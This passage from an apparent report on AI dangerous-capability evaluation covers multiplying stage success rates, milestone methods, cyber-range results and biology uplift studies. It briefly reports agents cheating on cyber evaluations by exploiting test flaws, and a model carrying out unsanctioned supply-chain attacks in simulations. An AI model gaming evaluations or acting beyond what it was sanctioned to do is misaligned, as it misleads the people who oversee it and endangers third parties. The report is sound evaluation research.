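The weakest-link model estimates end-to-end success at its upper limit, the lowest stage rate. This estimate is exact when successes at different stages overlap as much as possible, which could happen if one factor decided the result at every stage. Suppose targets differ only in how skilled their defenders are, and the system passes a stage whenever the defenders' skill is below the level it can handle there. The system can then pass every stage against any target it can beat at its weakest stage, so its end-to-end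 success rate equals its lowest stage rate.

The idea of a weakest link has a longer history in economics. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods, which benefit a whole community and depend on contributions from its members. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of these contributions. Hirshleifer examined cases where it is instead determined by the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, or by the largest, as when any one person's effort could win a prize that matters to everyone.

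Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same rules to computer security and illustrates them with a city's defences. If the city has one wall of uneven height, the chance of a successful defence depends on the wall's lowest point, but if it has several walls, the chance can depend on the highest one.

In these examples the minimum applies to amounts of effort or to heights. The defenders' chance of holding the city depends on the height of the wall's lowest point, and the rest of the wall adds no separate risk. When the scores are success rates, each stage usually does add a separate risk, so the lowest rate is usually better treated as a ceiling on overall success than as an estimate of it. The ceiling is still useful, because a system with a 1% success rate at an unavoidable stage cannot succeed in more than 1% of single attempts, however the stages are related.

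### Rules between the average and the minimum

An evaluator might want a summary that penalises weak stages more than the average does but still gives some credit for strong ones. Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula, so called because one number sets how easily one input can replace another throughout:

*M* = ((*s*₁ᵃ + *s*₂ᵃ + … + *s*ₙᵃ) / *n*)^(1/*a*)

Setting *a* to 1 gives the ordinary average. As *a* falls, weak stages count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *a* approaches zero and the minimum as *a* approaches minus infinity. For the five-stage example, it gives 0.76 at *a* = 1, 0.71 as *a* approaches zero, 0.63 at *a* = −1 and 0.35 at *a* = −10, approaching the minimum score of 0.30 as *a* falls further. Cornes and Hartley (2006) used a generalised form of this formula to study public goods that fall between Hirshleifer's extreme cases.

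Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* describes a simpler family of rules. Each rule is a weighted sum of the contributions, with weights that depend on their rank from smallest to largest. Equal weights give a sum, while putting all the weight on the smallest contribution gives the minimum. If an evaluator put half the weight on the lowest stage rate and divided the rest equally, the example would score 0.59.

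The geometric mean is easy to confuse with the product because it is the *n*th root of the product. It is the single rate that would give the same product if every stage had it. For five stages with a product of 0.175, the geometric mean is 0.71. Ten stages with a rate of 0.9 each have a geometric mean of 0.9 but a product of 0.35. The two rules rank systems in the same order if the number of stages is fixed, but only the product can estimate end-to-end success. No value of *a* in the constant-elasticity formula can produce the 0.175 in the example, because the formula never gives a result below the lowest rate.

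The geometric mean can still be a reasonable index. Ding and Wang use it to combine five properties of an online marketplace because excellence in four should not compensate for a zero in the fifth. An AI developer might use it for the same reason to track progress over time. However, the developer cannot tell from stage scores which value of *a* is right, and choosing *a* after seeing the results could move the index up or down without new evidence.

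### Repeated attempts

All the calculations so far allow one attempt at each stage. Someone who can try again after a failure may do much better. If every stage has the same rate *s* and the attempts are independent, *m* tries at each of *n* stages give

*S* = [1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ]ⁿ

When stages have different success rates, the same correction applies to each rate before multiplying. Allowing two tries raises a rate of 0.9 to 0.99, 0.8 to 0.96 and 0.3 to 0.51. In the five-stage example, this raises the product from 0.175 to 0.475, so the lowest single-attempt rate, 0.30, is no longer an upper limit on the product.

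The calculation is valid only if the system, or someone supervising it, can recognise a failure, the failure does not spoil later attempts, and a new attempt can succeed where an earlier one failed. If the last stage fails 70% of the time because the system can never handle 70% of targets, retrying those targets achieves nothing. An evaluator can check this by seeing whether repeated attempts succeed on the same targets or on different ones.

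Ding and Wang add that time, cost and limits on access restrict how often an agent can retry. If the number of tries for the whole chain is fixed, a longer chain has more stages that can fail and fewer tries for each. Spreading five extra tries evenly over the example gives 0.475, while keeping all five for the last stage gives 0.515, because extra tries help most where failure is common.

If a system has unlimited time and its failures do no harm, its chance of eventually succeeding approaches one, and the amount of work required becomes the important measure. That amount depends on progress retention, which is how much completed work the system keeps after a failed attempt. If it keeps all its progress and repeats only the failed stage, the example takes about eight stage attempts on average. If it has to start over after every failure, the average is about 23.

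The position of the bottleneck changes the average amount of work but not the product of the stage scores. Moving the 30% stage to the beginning would cut the average work from 23 stage attempts to 11, because most failures would happen before the system had done much. Kremer found a similar effect in a version of his model where workers do the tasks in sequence. Mistakes near the end destroy more valuable work, so the most skilled workers end up in the later stages.

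### Alternative routes

Adding a second method for completing a stage can raise end-to-end success even if the first method doesn't improve. Suppose the system's current method for the last stage succeeds 30% of the time, and a second method succeeds 50% of the time. If the two methods are independent and the system can try both, at least one works 65% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), and end-to-end success rises from 0.175 to 0.379.

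An evaluator should combine the two methods' success rates at the point where they branch, then multiply the result by the success rates of the stages they share. The complete routes have success rates of 0.175 and 0.292. Combining these as if they were independent gives 0.416, which is too high because a failure in any of the first four stages blocks both routes.

Alternative methods can also fail together. If the first works only on targets where the second also works, having both is no better than having the second alone, and end-to-end success is 0.292. This is Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, in which the strongest contribution determines the result. If the two methods never work on the same targets, one or the other works on 80% of targets, and end-to-end success is 0.467. Most undertakings combine necessary stages with alternative methods, and Varian notes that many systems mix the simple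 cases.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Many people object that multiplying a long list of probabilities pushes estimates too low. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

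The low forecast in August may have been reasonable. Arbital's main objection is to the probabilities for the last stages. A candidate who had already survived four stages would probably be much stronger than Silver had assumed, so the later probabilities should have been higher. People find it hard to revise their estimates enough after a success they are only imagining. They also overlook alternative routes and tend to choose moderate probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. For example, twenty stages at 80% each give a product of about 1%.

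Moderate changes in each probability can have a large effect even with few stages. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares compared an estimate of about 5% for an AI catastrophe with his own estimate of about 77%. He reached his by assigning the same three premises probabilities of about 85%, 95% and 95% and multiplying them. The chain rule does not help decide between these estimates, because they use different probabilities for the premises.

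Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) defends the method. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had already used conditional probabilities and knew of only one plausible route. He accepted that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages having succeeded, but argued that listing the steps helps people avoid overoptimistic plans. Businesses also use the method to predict how many visitors will become customers, and Kaufman thinks it does much better there than a single overall guess.

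The business example works because companies can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next. An evaluator who records conditional rates this way does not need moderate guesses. Testing the stages separately is less reliable, because the evaluator can repeat Silver's mistake of ignoring what earlier success reveals about the target. The objection is strongest for a weapons pathway, where nobody can safely test many of the stages and experts have to guess.

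A product of conditional probabilities can still be too low if it leaves out other routes to the outcome. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplied the probabilities of ten events and got a 0.4% chance of AI that could cheaply do almost all human work by 2043. When critics questioned the calculation in a forum discussion, the authors replied that they had accounted for the connections between events, and that their forecast for chip production would otherwise have been much lower. One commenter then added three possible events that could put progress back on track, each with a 5% chance, and the estimate rose to 14.2%, more than 30 times the original. The commenter's percentages were guesses too, but the example shows that even an unlikely route can dominate a very small product.

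Omitting a necessary stage causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. A stage with a 50% success rate should halve the estimate for any route that includes it, but people are bad at noticing when a stage is missing. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) examined how people judge diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. It found that people were "quite insensitive" to what the diagrams left out, and that they saw a cause as more important when the diagram divided it into two. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) likewise reported that when researchers remove causes from a diagram, people do not move all of the missing probability to the "all other" category. An evaluator who adds a stage for "anything else that could go wrong" may therefore still give it too high a success rate.

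Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on what the evaluator has missed. In the five-stage example, including the second method for the last stage would raise the estimate from 0.175 to 0.379, while including an unlisted stage with a 50% success rate would lower it to 0.087. An evaluator who missed both would still be close to the correct 0.19, because the two errors happen to nearly cancel.

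## Checking stage-based estimates against complete runs by AI agents

An evaluator can test a stage-based estimate by making one for a task that an AI agent sometimes finishes, then comparing it with how often the agent succeeds over many attempts at the whole task. Researchers have done this with ordinary computer tasks, and simulated networks allow a rougher comparison for cyber attacks. The results show that stage-based estimates can be far too low as well as too high.

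### The milestone method

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) proposed the milestone method for tasks that an agent completes too rarely to measure directly. The evaluator chooses intermediate results, called milestones, that the agent has to reach in a fixed order. For each milestone, the agent makes repeated attempts from a prepared state in which the earlier milestones are complete. The evaluator records the success rate for each milestone and multiplies the rates. This is the chain rule again, with the success rates from the prepared states as the conditional probabilities.

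Stage-based estimates are more precise when success is rare. If an agent completes 1% of its runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include no successes. If the same task has two milestones, each with a conditional success rate of 10%, 100 attempts at each should produce about ten successes per milestone, which is enough for a rough estimate of both rates.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, worked out how much the method helps. With *N* complete runs, the variance of the estimated success rate is *S*(1 − *S*)/*N*. With *N* attempts at each milestone, it is approximately

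*S*² × [(1/*c*₁ − 1) + … + (1/*c*ₙ − 1)] / *N*

which is never larger. In the example, the standard error falls from 1 percentage point to about 0.4. The method needs more attempts in total, since the agent makes *N* at every milestone, but each attempt covers only part of the task. The gain is large when success is rare and small when the agent usually succeeds.

Multiplying the milestone success rates gives the success rate for the whole task only if the agent must pass every milestone in order and starts each one from a state similar to those it would have reached by itself. Phuong and colleagues started the agent from a correct, human-written solution to the earlier milestones. Højmark and colleagues saved the agent's own successful attempts at each milestone and started the next from one chosen at random.

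The saved data also included how many messages the agent had left out of its limit of 30, so an attempt that had used most of them on the first milestone began the second with few left. This keeps stages from looking easy just because the agent starts each test with a full message limit. But the method works only if the agent sometimes passes each milestone, and an evaluator worried about a very hard stage may have no successful attempts to reuse.

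### Ten tasks, run both ways

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. They took most of the tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and chose ones in which each part depends on the one before, a choice that should favour the method. In one task, the agent calculates how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. In another, it follows a trail of text files, each with a puzzle that leads to the next. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 the other four. The researchers collected 100 complete runs of every task and 100 attempts at every milestone.

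They then graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone, in order, and the correct final answer. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Complete runs, strict grading | Complete runs, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39% | 46% | 79% |
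| Freon volume | 2 | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Food sales | 2 | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, nine of the ten observed rates fell within the confidence interval around the milestone estimate. The exception was the agent script task, which the agent completed once in 100 runs, above the interval's upper limit of 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.3%, 100 runs would include at least one success about a quarter of the time, so this miss could easily be due to chance.

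Under outcome grading, seven of the ten observed rates were above their intervals. The milestone estimates averaged 44%, while the agents reached the correct final answer in 58% of runs. The rates for the Collatz and marathon tasks were less than two percentage points above their intervals, which is well within the sampling error of 100 runs. But chance cannot explain the gaps of 35 to 40 points for the scavenger hunt and freon tasks.

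Højmark and colleagues attribute the error to the fixed sequence of milestones, which covers only some of the ways to succeed. In the freon task, 33 more runs succeeded under outcome grading than under strict grading, because the agent reached the right answer without passing both milestones as specified. Some agents may have taken a different route, and others may have given a wrong intermediate value and corrected it later. An estimate that multiplies milestone rates leaves out both kinds of success.

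The size of the error did not depend simply on the number of milestones. The repeated doubling task had eight milestones and almost no error, presumably because there is hardly any way to double a number eight times except in order. The freon task had only two milestones but one of the largest errors. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether each stage is unavoidable before trusting a product of stage success rates, and a few complete runs may be the easiest way to find out. If the agent succeeds by an unlisted route, the evaluator can add that route to the calculation.

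The tasks were short and harmless, and the models were from 2024, so the results cannot show how large the error would be for a cyber attack. Højmark and colleagues expect the error to grow as tasks become more complex. For example, an agent debugging a large program may be able to fix several faults in any order, so any fixed list of milestones is somewhat arbitrary. However, they used states the agent had reached itself, which avoided the overestimates that can come from tidy states prepared by a person.

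Outcome grading also rewards cheating. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent can get the final answer by exploiting a flaw in the test, which would not help it against a real target. An evaluator who counts only final answers therefore has to read the records of successful runs to separate useful shortcuts from cheating. Strict milestones would catch some of the cheating but would also reject useful shortcuts.

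Phuong and colleagues had a second method, expert best-of-N, for tasks where the agent cannot get past some milestone. At each step the agent proposes several possible next messages, ranked by the model's probabilities, and an expert chooses the first one that would make progress. If the expert chooses proposal number *i*, the method assigns the step a success rate of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is one half for the first proposal and one sixth for the second. The method then multiplies the rates for all the steps.

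Expert best-of-N halves its estimate even for a step at which the agent would almost never fail, and this made its results poor. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 96% of runs of the doubling task, but the method estimated 0.4%, the result of eight first choices in a row (1/2⁸). Højmark and colleagues found little correlation between these estimates and the real success rates, so the method could not even show which tasks were harder for the agent.

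### Finding the bottleneck with targeted help

Complete runs can also show where an agent fails, if the evaluator records its progress. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built security tasks with checkpoints for this purpose in *Beyond End-to-End Success*. Their main task was meant to test whether the agent could retain what it had learned. The agent had to explore a small set of simulated services, find a particular piece of information, complete a series of intermediate actions, and then use the information again to get the final result.

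Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15. In nine of its ten failures, Flash never found the information it was supposed to reuse. It finished five of the six runs in which it did find the information, so its low total doesn't show that it is bad at reusing information.

In the records of several failed runs, Flash kept trying to log in to a remote-access service when it should have looked through the web services. To test whether this explained the result, Shao and colleagues generated 92 versions of the task and ran the agent three times on each. In one run it received a hint about which services were web services and which was for remote login. In another it received a placebo message of the same length with no useful information, and in the third it received nothing. The hint did not reveal where the information was or how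 to use it.

Technical faults spoiled five of the placebo runs, which left 87 matched pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the information in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% with the placebo. In 32 pairs, only one run found the information, and in 29 of those it was the run with the hint. End-to-end success rose by the same amount, from 64.4% to 94.3%, because the agent almost always finished the task once it had found the information (205 of 210 valid runs across all three conditions). Choosing the right service was therefore a bottleneck for this model.

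The placebo was important because any interruption might change what an agent does. In a pilot with five versions of the task, the agent found the information twice with no message, four times with the placebo and five times with the hint. The placebo's apparent benefit was probably noise, because in the full study the placebo runs did slightly worse than the runs with no message.

Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the same messages and rules. In 91 matched pairs, the model found the information 98.9% of the time without the hint, so discovery was no longer the main obstacle. The hint lowered that rate to 79.1%. Only 36.1% of the runs that found the information went on to succeed, compared with 97.6% for the older model.

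The study does not establish why the newer model failed later on, or why the hint hurt it. The fixed set-up may have contributed, for example by limiting each response to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). Whatever the cause, a bottleneck is specific to a combination of model, task and set-up. A developer who found the bottleneck in last year's model and tested new models only on that stage would have missed the most common failures of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

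Targeted help also has practical limits for studying later stages. Shao and colleagues had first tried to help with reuse by reminding the agent of information it had already found. Only two of five pairs had both runs reach the point where the reminder was due, and all four of those runs succeeded anyway.

### Skill tests and simulated networks

AISI tests models both on isolated cyber skills and on longer attacks in cyber ranges, so its results can be used to compare the two. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The agent has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the network, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

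In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model solved expert-level capture-the-flag challenges in 73% of attempts. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten runs, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Treating the 73% challenge score as the success rate of every step gives 0.73³² ≈ 0.00004, or about one success in 24,000 runs. The observed rate was about 7,000 times higher. The chain rule still holds, because the challenge score is not the conditional success rate of a step. AISI's expert challenges typically require deep knowledge of cybersecurity, and some tasks in its skill tests would take an expert up to 12 hours. The steps of The Last Ones would take an expert less than 40 minutes each on average, so many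 of them must be much easier than an expert challenge.

The exponent is also arbitrary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same 32 steps as nine milestones. Applying the 73% challenge score to each milestone gives 0.73⁹, or about 6%, roughly 1,400 times the estimate from 32 steps. Correct conditional success rates would give the same product for steps and milestones, but this calculation uses 73% for both a single step and a group of several steps.

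The reverse calculation is more informative. If all 32 steps had the same conditional success rate, a 30% chance of finishing would imply a rate of 0.963 per step. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 runs, which implies a rate of 0.984. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double end-to-end success. An evaluator would need several hundred single-step attempts with each version to distinguish those two rates reliably.

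Ten complete runs give only a rough estimate of the end-to-end success rate. The older version's three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and the newer version's six in ten with 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed a second range that no model had finished before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

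The average of 22 steps casts doubt on the assumption that every step has the same success rate. If that rate were 0.963 and each run ended at its first failure, the average would be about 18 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that the April version completed, so the seven unfinished runs averaged nearly 18 steps each. Under the equal-step assumption, they would have averaged about 12. With so few runs, this is only suggestive, but it fits a pattern in which the model completes the early steps reliably and then gets stuck on a few hard ones.

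An unfinished run may also reflect the token budget more than the model's skill. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress up to that limit. A model can retry failed steps within a run, so a larger budget should raise its success rate on every step. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising such limits changes both agents' measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve. In earlier work, AISI explained that extra budget had rarely changed results until recently, because many models quickly stopped making progress, but that results under standard limits may now understate what models can do.

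Token budgets therefore have to be comparable before anyone combines stage scores or checks them against complete runs. In April, the expert challenges allowed up to 50 million tokens each, while a run of The Last Ones had 100 million for all 32 steps. In May, AISI limited the skill tests to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time.

Even with that lower limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's skill tests on every attempt. Each would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. Multiplying these perfect scores would predict that the model always completes The Last Ones, but the newer version failed in 4 of 10 runs. The April challenge scores, by contrast, give a prediction that is far too low. Neither set of tests measured how well the model performs each step after doing the previous ones itself.

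Starting the agent at each of the nine milestones, from states it had reached in earlier runs, would provide the right kind of stage score. Scenario benchmarks are a compromise that takes less work. CyScenarioBench, developed by the security company Irregular, gives the agent a connected situation to work through instead of an isolated puzzle. Such tests include some of the hand-offs that single challenges leave out, but a success rate on one scenario may not carry over to another network.

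### How close a range comes to a real attack

AISI's ranges start after someone has gained access to the network, a step that a real attack would have to include. Completing a range is therefore not end-to-end success. In effect, the whole range is one very long stage that starts from a prepared state, and its success rate is conditional on having gained access.

The ranges also have no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Suppose an agent gained entry in half of its attempts, and defenders then stopped half of the intrusions that would otherwise have succeeded. A 60% success rate on the range would become 15% for the whole attack.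 These numbers are invented, and a stronger agent might avoid detection if it had a reason to. AISI is building ranges with active defences, which would replace some of this guesswork with measurement.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an argument from some sceptics, who judge the tests by real-world outcomes. They argue that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating benchmark scores as forecasts of disaster. But the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what the models can do, because a catastrophe also requires an attacker who wants one, access to the target, and safeguards and defences that fail.

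AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, shows how a complete run can leave the skill of interest untested. The range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary IT, so its failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. If a model never reaches the industrial part, the range provides no estimate of its conditional success rate there.

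The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, so it must have had substantial industrial skill, at least for the systems in this simulation. It is impossible to tell from the April version's failures whether it already had that skill. A developer who took the earlier zero as evidence of a separate industrial barrier would have been relying on an obstacle in ordinary IT, where models were improving quickly. Starting some runs at the beginning of the industrial section would have tested for that barrier directly.

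Shao and colleagues ran into the same problem with a task meant to test whether agents retry a method after an unclear result. In all 20 runs designed for this comparison, the agents switched to another method or stopped before the second unclear result. They still succeeded in 18 runs, so the high success rate hid the fact that the runs had not tested this behaviour.

Agents may also act in ways that the designers of a range did not intend. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its software suppliers, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A score based on a fixed list of steps inside the target's own network would not count such an attack, even though it could matter more to an estimate of the danger than another completed step.

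### Ranking models

Component scores can rank models correctly even when they are useless for predicting a success rate. For example, 0.73³² gives an implausibly low estimate, but a model with a higher challenge score would still get a higher estimate. The ranking will be right as long as models with better component scores also tend to complete more of the longer task.

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single general factor can account for much of the difference between them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used this pattern in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They predicted a future model's general ability from its release date or computing power, then predicted its score on a particular benchmark from that ability. One of their measures of general ability was the first principal component of a set of benchmark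 scores, which is the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models. Another was a rating based on people's preferences between models' answers. After checking their methods on 38 existing models, they made forecasts for three agent benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of security challenges.

This approach uses earlier models' results to learn how general ability relates to performance on the target benchmark, rather than multiplying stage scores. It can therefore predict an actual success rate without anyone knowing how the stages interact. But it needs earlier models that have attempted the same task. If no model has completed an attack, there are no successes to show at what level of ability the success rate begins to rise. The forecasts may also fail if new models gain more from larger budgets than earlier models did.

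Models can also rank differently on complete runs than on isolated skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5 on isolated skills. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it did worse than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.6 on isolated skills but only Opus 4.5 on the range. It kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

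For both open models, the estimated lag behind the leading closed models was smaller on the skill tests than on the range. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on skills and nearly seven on The Last Ones. This is probably because a long attack also requires an agent to plan and keep track of its work. However, AISI warns that one cannot tell from a stalled run whether the agent lacked a cyber skill or the ability to sustain a long task. It also treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

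A ranking based on one stage is riskier than one based on many skills. Gemini 3.7 Flash found the information in Shao and colleagues' task in 98.9% of placebo runs, compared with 65.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the older model completed the task more often (64.4% to 44.0%). A general factor describes a tendency across many tests, and results on a single stage can easily differ from it.

Rankings also become uninformative when models reach the top of the scale. In May, both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview solved nearly all of AISI's longest skill tasks, so only the ranges could still distinguish them. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of ten runs and the newer Mythos Preview in 6 of ten, but that is too few runs to be confident about the order.

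A developer can use a ranking of models to judge whether a new system is closer to some danger than the previous one, but not to judge where an expert team would fall, because humans and AI models find different tasks hard. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find difficult. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours, but this does not measure how often a team would succeed. To compare models with expert teams, evaluators would need teams of specialists to attempt the same range under the same conditions.

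## Biology benchmarks and results in the laboratory

Virologists and AI models have answered the same written questions, which gives biology a comparison that cyber ranges lack. The best models score far above the virologists. But in a laboratory trial, novices with help from leading models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. The written scores were a poor guide to practical success, at least for untrained people working alone.

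### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures knowledge of laboratory methods and the ability to troubleshoot experiments. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks AI results, the questions cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find online. More than one option can be correct, so guessing works less well than on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

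The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of relevant virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Related tests have similar limits. For example, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers methods and troubleshooting for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons, but it too consists of written questions.

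The human reference score comes from virologists who each answered questions matched to their own specialty. eWeek reported that experts with internet access averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions from their own fields. Matching questions to specialties favored the experts, but it also means that the 22.1% averages individuals' scores on different subsets of the test rather than measuring a team's performance.

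Claude Opus 4.5 later extended the lead, scoring 48%, according to TakeOverBench. Scores from different reports are not always comparable, because some developers use only part of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report*, for instance, leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that require images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still includes the VCT in its evaluations for CB-1, the company's threshold for known weapons.

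When models scored below the experts on tests like this, developers could use the results to help rule out danger. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that they can no longer do this because models now outscore the experts on most biology benchmarks.

### A team's test score and the risk of an epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3% for 2028. The median estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT by early 2026.

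The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. Most participants had not expected AI to reach that level until after 2030.

The experts' estimate of the risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. They gave that figure for a world in which AI had reached this level years earlier than they expected, so some of the increase may reflect what such rapid progress would imply about AI in general. Now that the condition has turned out to be easier to meet than they thought, they might reasonably decide that passing the test is weaker evidence of danger.

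The survey also asked about a practical result. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular live virus, the median expert estimated a risk of 1.25%, slightly less than for the written test. That is hard to justify, because half of non-experts making a virus is much stronger evidence of danger than a model answering questions about virology. (Safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material would bring the 1.25% down to 0.4%.)

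A team's score on a written test reflects one part of teamwork, the ability to recognise a good answer. Suppose five virologists each have a 22% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another. There is a 71% chance that at least one of them has the right answer (1 − 0.78⁵), but the team could score 71% only if its members always recognised it. If they picked one of their answers at random, they would still score 22%.

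The score does not reflect other parts of a team's work, such as handling equipment, repeating a failed step or keeping a project going for months. Each question also comes with a clear description of the problem, written by an expert, whereas in a laboratory someone first has to notice that something is wrong and decide which observations matter. A novice who misses the important detail may ask the model the wrong question and get a correct but useless answer.

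*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much of a model's written ability novices could use. Across eight biology benchmarks, including the VCT, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so some of the models' ability did not carry over to the novices even when the only task was to answer questions on a computer.

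### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in the laboratory, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Earlier studies of practical laboratory work had at most ten participants. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

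The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. All participants had safety training, a four-hour introduction to using language models and access to a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The study's computers blocked email and messaging so nobody could get outside help. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

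The study had five tasks: micropipetting, RNA quantification, and a core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The main measure was how many participants completed the whole core sequence. Four of the 77 participants with access to AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). One more or one fewer success would change either rate by more than a percentage point, so this difference means very little.

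Models seemed to help most with cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference was just short of statistically significant. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, although the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks. The model group also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

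Hong and colleagues then pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from moderate harm to large benefit, but make a very large benefit unlikely.

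The researchers estimated that the chance of completing all three core tasks was 1.32 times as high in the model group, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the 1.42 to each task separately would give 2.9 (1.42³). Their statistical model used the data for each task, including molecular cloning, where the model group did slightly worse. It also allowed for the same people succeeding at several tasks.

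The results favour models more when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on all but the last step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a participant who reaches a late step is also counted at every earlier one. When the researchers analysed how far each participant got, they found an 81% to 96% probability that models had a positive effect, depending on the task.

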